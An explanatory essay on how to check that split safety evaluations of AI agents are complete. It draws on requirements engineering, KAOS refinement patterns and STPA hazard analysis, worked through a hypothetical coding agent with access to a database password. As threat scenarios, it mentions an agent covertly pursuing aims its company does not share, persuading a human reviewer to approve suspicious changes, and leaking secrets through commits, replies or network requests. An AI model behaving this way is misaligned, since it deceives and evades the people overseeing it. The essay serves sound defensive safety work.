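# Checking that decomposed safety evaluations of AI agents are complete

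## What it means for a split safety question to be complete

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands, to complete a task. Before a company puts an agent to work, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. Evaluators usually replace that question with narrower ones, test those, and infer the answer to the original from the results.

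The usual form for such an inference is a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that complying with fixed design rules made developers examine safety comprehensively. The paper's sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI model shows why evaluators have to split the question. Its objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. No test can measure that probability, because evaluators would need to observe tens of millions of years of operation. The sketch therefore breaks the objective down into testable claims that the model lacks particular dangerous capabilities,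 and these claims have to "collectively imply" the objective.

If the claims do not together cover the whole safety question, every claim can be true and every test can pass while the system remains dangerous. The test results will not reveal the gap, because nobody wrote a test for the missing part, and more testing only adds confidence in the claims already covered.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write product code. The case's top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. It allows 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice, 1 in 40,000 for honest mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues an aim the company does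 not share. These add up to 1 in 10,000, but the sum limits the total risk only if every harmful scenario falls into some branch. Leaving a scenario out makes the total wrong, whereas counting one twice only makes it too cautious. The case states separately that each scenario goes to exactly one branch, and that scenarios with several causes go to the branch of the dominant cause. Barrett and colleagues record a doubt about this rule because nobody has yet tried it on scenarios with several causes.

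### A coding agent and a secret

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on its software. The agent reads issues (bug reports and requests that staff file), edits the code repository, runs shell commands, and opens pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the main code. One person approves each pull request. Commercial products already work much like this. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes a cloud agent that picks up a task from an issue, changes the code, runs automated tests, and opens a pull request. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the person who requested the work cannot approve it.

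The agent has access to a secret, such as the password to a customer database. A *hazard* is a state or event that, with the surrounding conditions, can lead to harm. One hazard here is that a secret leaves the company through the agent. The harm comes later, when somebody finds the password and uses it. The matching *safety goal* is the condition that must hold for the company to avoid the hazard, which here is that no secret leaves the company through the agent.

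Evaluators might split that goal into two *subgoals*, smaller statements that they can test or assign to someone:

- the agent writes no secret into a pull request;
- no shell command that the agent runs sends a secret to a machine outside the company.

To conclude that the goal holds, the evaluators rely on both the subgoals and *domain assumptions*, which are statements about the world or the deployment that the tests do not establish. For example, they assume that the testers' idea of a secret matches what the company would mind losing, and that pull requests and shell commands are the only ways a secret could leak. The second is a *closure assumption*, a domain assumption that the listed causes, channels or cases are the only ones. A split is *complete* when the subgoals and the domain assumptions together logically imply the goal. Requirements engineers call a split a *refinement*.

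Closure assumptions are easy to miss because drawing two boxes under a third makes one implicitly. They also fail in ordinary ways. For example, Copilot's cloud agent works behind a firewall that blocks connections to unauthorised machines by default, but GitHub states that the firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover the servers that link the agent to external tools and data, or processes that run during configured setup steps. Evaluators who tested shell commands thoroughly and concluded that no data could get out would be wrong if the company connected an unsafe external tool.

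Writing the assumption down at least lets a reviewer challenge it. The robotics case borrows a three-part definition of situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances, from an earlier safety case. Barrett and colleagues state as a separate premise that the three components cover all of situational awareness, and they judge that premise to be "completeness asserted without evidence".

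### Where an evaluation can leave a gap

A hazard may be missing from the list. Microsoft's page on the Copilot agent lists three risks, with mitigations for each: the agent pushes code, it has access to sensitive information, and hidden instructions in the text it reads may steer it. The list omits a risk that GitHub's card warns about, that code generated by Copilot may contain security vulnerabilities. The page is a training unit, not a full hazard analysis, and it does tell readers to review the agent's output. But a team that used its three entries as the list of hazards would split each one carefully and never ask whether the agent's code makes the product less secure.

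A split can also list a hazard and still be incomplete, because meeting the subgoals would not be enough to meet the goal. The unexamined link to an external tool is one example. In a numerical example from the robotics case, Barrett and colleagues divide harm from scheming into harm through product code and harm that the agent does directly to the company's own systems. The limit for harm through product code is 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for direct harm. They mark the allocation as not yet set, but if these figures were final, harm through product code could stay within its limit while total harm from scheming exceeded the allowance.

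Finally, a test may not establish its subgoal. Suppose testers plant a fake password in the repository, give the agent fifty tasks, and never see it copy the password out. Fifty tasks may be too few, or the agent may have recognised the test. These measurement problems would remain even if the split were perfect. A split is incomplete when it misses a hazard, or when meeting all its subgoals would still not show that the agent is safe.

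A weak test matters to completeness only where it conceals one of those faults. If the testers check pull requests with a scanner that recognises the standard formats of access keys, they show only that no key in a standard format appears, and a pull request containing a customer's home address would pass. The testers still record "no secret in a pull request" as passed, and nobody notices that part of the hazard no longer has a tested subgoal. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports all these faults in one safety case: risk categories that leave out combined risks, an unproven premise about what severe harm requires, and narrow tests.

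Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and found that testing accounted for the largest share of contributions and requirements work for the smallest. Most of the methods for checking that a split is complete are older than LLM-based agents and come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering for working out what a system has to achieve.

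### Zave and Jackson's condition

In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They separated the machine that engineers will build from the environment, the part of the real world that the project concerns. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page collects their definitions. A *requirement* describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. *Domain knowledge* describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A *specification* states something that engineers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between them as

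D, S ⊨ R

This means that whenever the domain statements D and the specification S both hold, the requirement R holds too. Zave says the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what successful completion of requirements engineering means. The statements must also be consistent with one another, because a contradictory set implies anything.

The definition of a complete split is the same condition, with the safety goal in place of R, the subgoals in place of S, and the domain assumptions in place of D.

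An example about a car shows how much work D does. In van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, the designers of an automatic handbrake want it to release when the driver wants to set off. The controller has no access to the driver's wishes. It can read a variable for engine speed and set a variable that operates the brake, so the specification is that when the first variable reads "up", the second becomes "off". Four assumptions connect this to the driver:

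- the driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to start;
- the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator;
- the engine variable reads "up" exactly when the engine speeds up;
- the brake releases exactly when its control variable is "off".

The requirement follows logically from these premises, but one of them is false. An engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake could release with nobody's foot on the pedal. No test of the controller against its specification would catch this, because the controller meets its specification.

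Van Lamsweerde sorts the contents of D by how far engineers can trust them. A *domain property* holds because of natural laws or physical constraints. A *domain hypothesis* also describes the world but may stop being true. An *expectation* prescribes how a person or component should behave, but the machine cannot enforce it. In the company with the coding agent, "no external tool is connected" is a hypothesis that a single configuration change can make false. "The approver reads every changed line" is an expectation, and the company may need a written procedure to make it more likely to hold.

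### Goals, agents and trees in KAOS

KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") extends this reasoning from a single step to a whole tree of goals. Van Lamsweerde describes the method in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, after more than fifteen years of research and industrial projects. In KAOS, a goal is a statement of what the system should achieve, and the system includes the people and devices around the software. An agent is any active component responsible for a goal, so the approver and the firewall are agents, as well as the coding agent.

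Analysts extend the tree downwards by asking how to achieve a goal and upwards by asking why anyone wants it. They stop splitting when they can assign responsibility for each remaining subgoal to a single agent. A subgoal is a requirement if its agent is part of the software under development, and an expectation if its agent is a person or some other part of the environment.

The tree branches in two ways. In an AND-refinement, satisfying all the subgoals is enough to satisfy the parent, while in an OR-refinement, satisfying any one of the alternative branches is enough. For example, the company could keep its secrets from leaking by meeting both subgoals, on pull requests and on shell commands, or by giving the agent a repository and a machine that hold no secrets. Each alternative needs its own assumptions and has to suffice on its own. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements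 Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier require a proof for each formal AND-refinement that the subgoals jointly entail the parent.

In KAOS, a "hazard" is an obstacle to a safety goal, meaning a possible condition under which the goal fails. Most safety engineers use the word more broadly.

### Complete relative to what

In KAOS, a set of requirements is complete if, for every identified goal, the requirements, expectations and domain properties together imply the goal. Van Lamsweerde adds that this completeness is relative to the known domain properties and the identified goals and expectations. This is the central difficulty, because a set of requirements can meet the definition and still miss a hazard that nobody thought of or a route out of the company that nobody knew about.

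A split can also be made complete easily, by adding an assumption. If we add "there is no other way for a secret to leave" to the two subgoals about the coding agent and the other assumptions, the implication holds whatever the company's network looks like. Logic alone can't establish whether the added sentence is true, because that depends on the network. Demonstrating completeness therefore shifts the doubt from the split to the assumptions. This is useful because a network administrator can read a written assumption about outgoing connections and recognize that it is false.

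More of D tends to stay unwritten when a system uses machine learning, because a learned model's behaviour depends on its training data and operating conditions, often in ways that no engineer stated as an assumption. Bennaceur and colleagues searched for such assumptions by running an automated braking system through generated scenes in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The vehicle failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, some with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and some with bad weather. The researchers say they do not claim to find all possible real-world failures, only to explore systematically the properties of the domain that someone has made explicit. Their software can also generate pets and running pedestrians, but the simplified experiments they report concentrate on size, clothing and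 weather, so even an exhaustive search of those factors would not test how the vehicle responds to a dog in the road.

For AI agents, the written description of the world may also be at an early stage. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners and concluded that teams scope a need, build the agent, watch what it does and then revise its requirements, rather than fixing them at the start. The study recruited interviewees through professional contacts, referrals and an open call, and it describes how teams work without measuring how much they overlook. But if teams learn what an agent should do partly by watching it, a split made before the first deployment rests on a less complete description of the world than one made some months later.

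Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals and assumptions also tend to be too ideal, and that people, devices or software will occasionally behave in unexpected ways that violate them. One of their examples, from a system for handling papers at a scientific journal, is the assumption that reviewers are reliable. A company that counts on one busy person to spot a password in a pull request makes much the same assumption.

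## Drawing up the list of hazards

The definition of a complete split assumes a list of hazards, so analysts have to draw one up first. They have to start by writing down which system the list covers, including its tools, because the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

For the coding agent, the system description lists the model and its version, its tools, what it remembers between tasks, and its permissions, such as which repositories it can change and which passwords it can read. Memory is easy to leave out, but an agent that keeps notes could copy a password into them and paste it into a different project's pull request weeks later. People who assume the agent starts each task afresh would miss this hazard.

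The analysts also need to say where the system ends and its environment begins. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, recommends drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. That puts the approver and the firewall inside the system, and the public software libraries that the agent downloads outside it. The analysts then state which harms are in scope, which they have deliberately excluded, and how long the analysis holds. Here that could be three months, or until somebody changes the model, its tools or its permissions.

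### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA begins with *losses*, meaning anything of value that the people concerned are not willing to lose. The company might list the confidentiality of its customers' data, a working product, and its own records. The analysts then look for hazards that could lead to each loss. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system and not the fault that produces it. "The firewall crashes" is therefore a cause, and analysts who write it down as a hazard will tend to overlook the other ways in which data can get out. "The agent behaves unsafely" is no better, since it leaves open which states are unsafe. Suppose the analysts start with three hazards:

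- H1: a secret leaves the company through the agent;
- H2: the product contains a security vulnerability that the agent introduced;
- H3: the agent has destroyed or altered company data that nobody can restore.

Next the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Staff direct the agent by filing issues. The agent acts on the repository and on the machine where it runs commands, and it gets back test results and error messages. The approver decides what enters the main code. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow shows only that a command can be sent, so analysts should not assume that anyone obeys it.

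Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw. If the approver sees the changed lines but not the commands the agent ran, the approver is responsible for preventing secrets from leaking but has no information about one of the two ways they could leak.

### Two control actions of the coding agent

The analysts take each command in the diagram, called a *control action* in STPA, and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not (or with the wrong content), gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. A command together with the circumstances that make it dangerous is an *unsafe control action*. The definition includes the circumstances because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design.

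| What goes wrong | The agent runs a shell command | The agent opens a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| It does not act | It skips the security tests after changing the login code (H2) | It closes an issue about a vulnerability without proposing a fix (no hazard listed) |
| It acts when it should not, or with the wrong content | It deletes a directory that holds the only copy of some records (H3) | The proposed change contains the database password (H1) |
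| Wrong time or order | It converts the customer database before the backup has finished (H3) | It proposes a change before the security tests have finished, and the approver merges it (H2) |
| Wrong duration | A test server that it started is still running after the task, with the agent's permissions (no hazard listed) | Not applicable, because opening a pull request is a single event |

Two of the entries lead to none of the three hazards. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a sign that a hazard may be missing, and tell analysts to go back and revise the list. The company would add two:

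- H4: the product has a known vulnerability that the company's records show as fixed;
- H5: a program that the agent started keeps running with the agent's permissions after the task has ended.

People who only ask what a coding agent might do wrong are unlikely to think of H4 or H5, because H4 comes from the agent doing nothing and H5 from a harmless command that nobody stopped.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", and the claim is plausible for the categories themselves. A controller either gives a command or does not, and if it does, the command can be unsafe only because of its content, its circumstances, when it starts or how long it lasts. But the proof covers only the ways a listed command can be unsafe, not whether the analysts listed every command. For example, a pull request that stays open too long belongs under the command to close it, much as the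 handbook deals with a brake unit that stays off too long under the command to switch it on. If "close a pull request" is missing from the diagram, the problem will not appear in any table.

Analysts need to search separately for the circumstances that make a command hazardous. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas has them choose the variables that matter to a command and list every combination of their values. His example is a valve that isolates the steam line in a nuclear power plant. Three pipes may each be ruptured or intact, and the other cooling systems may be adequate or inadequate, which gives 16 combinations. Software can generate the table of combinations, and engineers judge each row. In seven rows, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous, and the designers have to resolve that conflict before an operator faces it. The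 table covers every combination of the four variables, but it misses any hazard that depends on a variable the analysts didn't choose.

### Loss scenarios and the finished list

In the last step, the analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad procedure, received a bad command from another controller, or formed a false belief about the state of things. For example, the agent might put the password into a pull request because it mistakes a live configuration file for a template with dummy values. If the analysis includes security, the analysts also ask whether an attacker could have caused the false belief.

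A hazard can also occur when everyone gives the right commands, and analysts using STPA check for this separately. Suppose the approver notices the password and rejects the pull request. The agent had already uploaded its changes to the repository to open the request, so if outsiders can read that repository, the password has already leaked. Evaluators who relied on the approver to enforce "no secret leaves the company" would discover this only by tracing the rejection through to its effect.

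All this takes time. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions (one per control action in each of four categories) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe control action).

Suppose the company works through the remaining commands, including those of the approver and the staff who file issues, and adds seven hazards to H1 to H5, for a total of twelve. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, because reviewers find it harder to see what is missing from a long list. The company could group its hazards into a shorter list and keep the twelve as subdivisions, since different people will have to test them.

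### Taxonomies, guidewords and component failures

A quicker way to get a list is to take one from a published taxonomy of AI risks, but such a list may leave out a lot. For the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, launched in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues extracted 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and sorted them into 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 70%. If anything, these figures overstate the frameworks' coverage, because the subdomains were themselves built from published frameworks and don't account for risks that all of them missed.

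Breadth aside, a taxonomy lists kinds of harm, but the company needs to know which states of its own system lead to them. An entry such as "loss of privacy" would remind the company of H1, but not that a rejected pull request may already have leaked the password, because that depends on how the company's repository works. Taxonomies seem more useful for checking a list that the analysts have already derived themselves. If a taxonomy entry matches nothing on the list, either it is out of scope, and somebody should write down why, or the list is missing a hazard.

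Chemical engineers developed a more systematic approach, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). A team goes through the design piece by piece and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "as well as" and "other than" to what each piece should do. For a pull request that should contain a bug fix, "as well as" could lead the team to consider one that also contains a password, and "other than" could lead them to consider a fix for a different bug. The guidewords are good prompts, and they overlap a lot with STPA's four categories. But HAZOP looks for deviations from the intended design, so it can miss hazards in the design itself. For example, if the company meant to give the agent access to the whole customer database, an agent that reads all of it isn't deviating from the design.

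*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the components instead. For each one, engineers list how it can fail and what would follow. This works well for parts such as pumps and valves. An FMEA of the coding agent's surroundings would include a firewall crash. It would be less likely to include the gap in the GitHub firewall, which does not cover connections to external tools even when it works as designed, because no component has failed.

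Leveson and Thomas collect accidents of this kind. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device worked as intended, so an engineer who examined the cars one component at a time would have found nothing wrong.

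### What the comparisons show

The evidence for STPA over the older methods goes beyond examples, but it is weaker than its proponents suggest. Leveson and Thomas say that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found, along with many more, and at lower cost. The *STPA Primer* states more generally that the causes found with STPA are a "superset" of those found with other techniques.

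In theory, an STPA can express anything that an FMEA can, because STPA's model of accidents includes component failures as well as bad interactions. But a particular team won't necessarily write all of it down. A tired team using STPA may well list fewer component failures than a fresh team using FMEA, whose forms cover only component failures.

Counting scenarios is also a poor way to compare methods, because one team may write as five scenarios what another writes as one. A better test is to give analysts a system that has had an accident, without telling them so, and see who finds the cause. The Electric Power Research Institute set up such a test with a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system. Thomas lists it as a "blind study to test multiple methods" and see which could identify the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that only STPA found the cause in some comparisons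 with a concealed accident, but they give no figures and do not name the comparisons.

Even a clear win in such a test would be limited evidence, because the test covers only one accident, and a method designed to find bad interactions will do well if a bad interaction caused that accident. The Institute's own reports on digital systems in nuclear plants were more cautious, concluding that no single method, as it stood, could deal with all the hazards. They suggested combining two established methods.

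The results of a trial with staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agree with the handbook, though the staff added qualifications. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes six seminars and four workshops with 59 participants, from summer hires to people with more than twenty years' experience. Using STPA, participants found real flaws in designs and requirements that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, these were training sessions, and no second group spent the same hours on the same systems using a traditional method, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from STPA and how much from a fresh look with an expert in the room.

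The participants wrote the report's section on what to do next, which is franker than the findings. They write that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people who do it, and that the agency did not understand well what else affects quality. This worried them most when a licence applicant's safety argument would rest substantially on the claim that STPA had identified all significant hazards.

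Several of these sources involve the same few people. Leveson devised the accident model behind STPA, and Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the slides and the report on the trial. People who know a method best will use it best, and are also the most likely to publish a comparison that favors it. Thomas and colleagues do say that researchers independent of the method's developers have also found it more effective for hazards with systemic causes. Even so, I read the evidence as showing only that STPA regularly finds interaction problems that other methods miss, since nobody has shown that it finds all of them.

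### STPA applied to frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the published safety frameworks of most developers of the largest AI models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. To see what a systematic method would add, Mylius applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company with access to valuable code.

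Most of what he added concerned people and organisations. Staff might delay shutting the agent down because a project was urgent, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. An agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. A software fault might go unnoticed because nothing confirmed that a command had taken effect. The reviewer example shows why it helps to draw the whole system. The hazard requires both a person who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can persuade them, and an analyst who looked at only one of these might see no problem. The company with the coding agent also has such a channel if the agent writes the pull request descriptions that the approver reads.

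It is hard to say how much credit STPA deserves for this. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps were easy to find, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same ones. He also assumed that earlier threat modelling had supplied a list of 18 hazards, rather than using STPA to find them, and traced one through four unsafe control actions to its causes. His study therefore supports using STPA to find out how a known hazard could arise, but provides almost no evidence on whether STPA would have found a hazard missing from the list.

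Mylius illustrates the effort involved with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start.

### When a language model does the analysis

Much of STPA consists of filling in tables, so it is natural to give the work to a language model. Early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two evaluations in which about half or less of the models' output was correct. Those models are now several generations old, and the more interesting problem is what the output omits.

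*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents a model from skipping steps. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and category, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. For every unsafe action, the software adds a slot for a constraint that would prevent it.

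In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself and listed 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Every unsafe action was linked to a hazard and a constraint, and every hazard had at least one unsafe action. Tetteh and colleagues point out that their software guaranteed most of this, though not that every hazard would be used. The model never marked a slot as not applicable, although the question about duration makes no sense for instantaneous commands. Some of the 156 unsafe actions may therefore be there only because there was a slot to fill.

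The researchers also gave the tool to models from five vendors and had each analyse an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183, although both used the same slots-and-links software. The software creates slots only for the commands in a model's control structure, so a model that draws a sparse control structure gets few slots, fills them all, and still ends with an unbroken chain.

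Longer lists are not necessarily better. Tetteh and colleagues had no list from human experts to compare with, so some of the 183 may be repetitions, and the models might all have missed the same hazard. Repeating the analysis doesn't show that a list is complete either, because a model can leave out the same things each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly 112 unsafe actions for the brake on each of three runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 152. In another case, eight answers from DeepSeek-V3 were cut off or otherwise unreadable, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. It logged the reason, but someone who read only the finished table would think those eight questions had been considered and ruled out.

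All of these checks compare one part of the record with another. They can show that each listed hazard has an unsafe action and that each unsafe action has a constraint, but they cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the record. If the company deleted H4, the vulnerability that the records show as fixed, from its list of twelve hazards, along with every unsafe action and constraint that belongs only to H4, the remaining links would be intact and the analysis would still pass. Even an empty list would pass. To learn whether anything is missing, the company needs something from outside the record, such as an accident that the analysts did not know about or a second team's list. A second list can also support a statistical estimate of what both teams missed.

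## Checking that the subgoals together imply the goal

Once the company has a list of hazards, it can turn each one into a safety goal and split the goal into subgoals. Somebody then has to check whether meeting the subgoals would be enough. Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, sets three conditions on a split of a goal G into subgoals SG₁ to SGₙ, where Dom stands for what the analysts take to be true of the domain:

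- completeness: {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G;
- consistency: {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false;
- minimality: if the analysts drop any one subgoal, the rest no longer entail G.

The practical way to check completeness is to look for a counterexample, a situation in which every subgoal and every assumption is true but the goal is false. The split is complete if and only if no counterexample is possible.

The consistency condition prevents the check from passing just because the analysis contradicts itself. Suppose the company forbids the coding agent from using any network, but elsewhere in the same analysis assumes that the agent downloads public software libraries for every task. No situation satisfies both statements, so nobody can find a counterexample, and the check would pass whatever the goal was.

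Minimality matters less for safety. Van Lamsweerde is concerned that superfluous subgoals become unnecessary requirements, and they also give evaluators unnecessary tests to run. But a subgoal the proof doesn't need can still be worth keeping. "The agent's machine holds no customer passwords" may be superfluous if the other subgoals already cover every way out, but it would protect the company if somebody had overlooked one. A failed minimality check is a reason to ask why the subgoal is there, but not necessarily to delete it.

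### The coding agent's secret

The company's first attempt at H1, the leaked secret, had one subgoal about pull requests and one about shell commands. The hazard analysis then showed that a secret can leak when the agent uploads its changes, before anyone approves or rejects the pull request. So the company rewrites that subgoal to cover *commits*, the saved sets of changes that the agent uploads. It also notices that the agent answers questions on issues, and that people outside the company can read some of the answers. The new draft has two subgoals:

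- no reply contains a secret;
- no commit contains a secret.

It also has a closure assumption, that data leaves only by replies, commits or the agent's outbound network requests.

Let L mean that a secret leaves through the agent, and let R, K and N mean that a reply, a commit or a network request, respectively, contains a secret. The closure assumption becomes L → (R ∨ K ∨ N), the subgoals are ¬R and ¬K, and the goal is ¬L. To find a counterexample, the analysts suppose that L is true. Then R, K or N must be true, and the subgoals rule out R and K, which leaves N. The agent could make N true by running a shell command that sends a password to an outside server. The closure assumption and both subgoals would still hold, but the goal would fail.

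The analysts therefore add a third subgoal, ¬N, which states that no outbound network request contains a secret. L now requires at least one of R, K and N to be true, but the subgoals make all three false. No counterexample is left, so the split is complete. It is also minimal, because a secret could get out again if any of the three subgoals were removed. A secret could also get out if the closure assumption were removed.

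| Statement removed | What could then happen |
|---|---|
| No reply contains a secret | The agent quotes the password when it answers a question on an issue |
| No commit contains a secret | The agent saves the password in a configuration file and uploads it |
| No network request contains a secret | The agent runs a command that sends the password to an outside server |
| Data leaves only in these three ways | A backup service copies the agent's notes to another company |

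The analysts found the missing subgoal only because the closure assumption already included network requests. If they had written "data leaves only by replies or commits", the two original subgoals would have passed the check, and the analysts would have missed the shell command. The check depends on a complete list of the ways data can leave, so somebody still has to compare that list against the network, the backup service and the external tools.

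Translating the subgoals into symbols can also hide a gap. Suppose the agent puts the first half of the password in a reply and the second half in a commit. If "a secret" means a whole password, no reply or commit contains a secret, and data has left only in the listed ways. All the subgoals are true as worded in English, but the secret has leaked. The formula L → (R ∨ K ∨ N) excludes this case because it encodes the assumption that a leaked secret travels in one piece, which the English sentence about data does not include. An encoded password raises the same problem if the subgoals refer to the literal text and the goal refers to the information. The company could close the gap by rewording the subgoals to forbid any part of a secret in any form, but they would then be much harder to test.

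### Splits that somebody has already proved

Proving from scratch that each set of subgoals implies its goal takes a long time and usually needs an expert. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) provides a catalogue of common ways to split a goal, written as patterns with blanks. Each pattern is proved once, and analysts who fill in the blanks can reuse the proof.

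The patterns use temporal logic, in which C ⇒ ◇T means that whenever C holds, T holds then or at some later moment. For the coding agent, C might be "a password is in a commit" and T might be "the password no longer works", because the company wants to cancel any leaked password.

The *milestone* pattern puts an intermediate step M between C and T. Its subgoals are C ⇒ ◇M and M ⇒ ◇T. Here M could be an alert. A scanner raises one for every password in a commit, and staff cancel the password after each alert. If the goal has a deadline, the time limits of the subgoals must total no more than that deadline. A company that wants passwords cancelled within an hour could allow 20 minutes for the alert and 40 for the staff. If it allowed an hour for each, both subgoals could hold while a password kept working for two hours. Van Lamsweerde splits an ambulance service's 14-minute target in this way,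 with the choice of an ambulance and its dispatch as milestones.

The *case split* deals with different circumstances separately. For example, an engineer might cancel the password if one is on duty, and a script might cancel it if not. The cases must cover every moment at which C can hold. Splitting the time into "office hours" and "nights", for instance, would leave out Saturday afternoon. The pattern also requires that the cases not overlap, although the proof works without that.

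Van Lamsweerde's published diagram of this pattern contains an error. It calls the results of the two cases T1 and T2, and its last condition is that T1 *and* T2 together lead to T. But only one case arises at a time. If an engineer is on duty, the script doesn't run and T2 never happens, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the password will stop working. The condition should be that T1 *or* T2 leads to T. This is presumably a misprint, but a team that copied the diagram would be citing a proof for a split that is incomplete.

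The *guard* pattern is for a result that has to wait for some condition D, and it has three parts:

- C ⇒ ◇D: whenever C holds, D eventually holds;
- C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T: whenever both hold, T eventually follows;
- C ⇒ C W T: once C holds, it goes on holding unless T happens.

People tend to forget the last part. Suppose C is "an issue about a vulnerability is open", D is "a security engineer is free", and T is "somebody has merged a fix". Suppose also that an engineer always becomes free eventually, and that a free engineer always gets an open issue fixed. The vulnerability can still go unfixed if the agent closes the issue on Monday and the engineer becomes free on Tuesday, because the issue is no longer in the queue. This is hazard H4, an unfixed vulnerability that the company's records show as fixed. The missing subgoal is that the issue stays open until somebody merges a fix.

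Van Lamsweerde proves the guard pattern in eleven lines. D must eventually happen. By then, either T has already happened or C still holds. If C still holds, C and D hold together, so T follows. His example is a train that should move on to the next stretch of track. The draft subgoals are that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that the train moves on when it does. Comparing the draft with the pattern reveals a missing subgoal, that the train waits where it is until the signal turns.

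The split of the secret doesn't exactly fit any of these formulas because its goal is that something never happens. It is still a kind of case split, in which the closure assumption serves as the condition that the cases cover everything.

Another pattern in the catalogue covers the common case where the component responsible for a goal can't observe the condition the goal refers to, like the scanner that recognises only standard key formats. The pattern replaces that condition with an observable one and adds a subgoal requiring the two to agree. The company would have to write down both "the scanner blocks every commit that it flags" and "the scanner flags every commit that contains a secret". Evaluators who test only the blocking leave the second, harder subgoal untested.

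### Side-claims in safety cases

Safety cases use the same logic in different words. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a set of test results, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence or subclaims to the claim they support.

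A *side-claim*, or *warrant*, is the statement that justifies such a step. In the example, the top claim would be that no secret leaves through the agent, and the three subgoals would be the subclaims. The side-claim would be that data leaves only by replies, commits or network requests, and that nobody can piece a secret together from fragments. It needs its own evidence, perhaps a network diagram and a review of every connected tool.

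The robotics company's safety case has side-claims of this sort, including its rule that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch. In the part of the case about overseeing the agent's code, Barrett and colleagues withdrew an inherited warrant. They also raised three timing challenges to a claim about taking the agent down: the delay between detection and response, growth in capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. The third challenge identifies a clear failure of entailment, because even if the company switches the agent off the moment it detects a problem, robots that already run the agent's code will keep running it.

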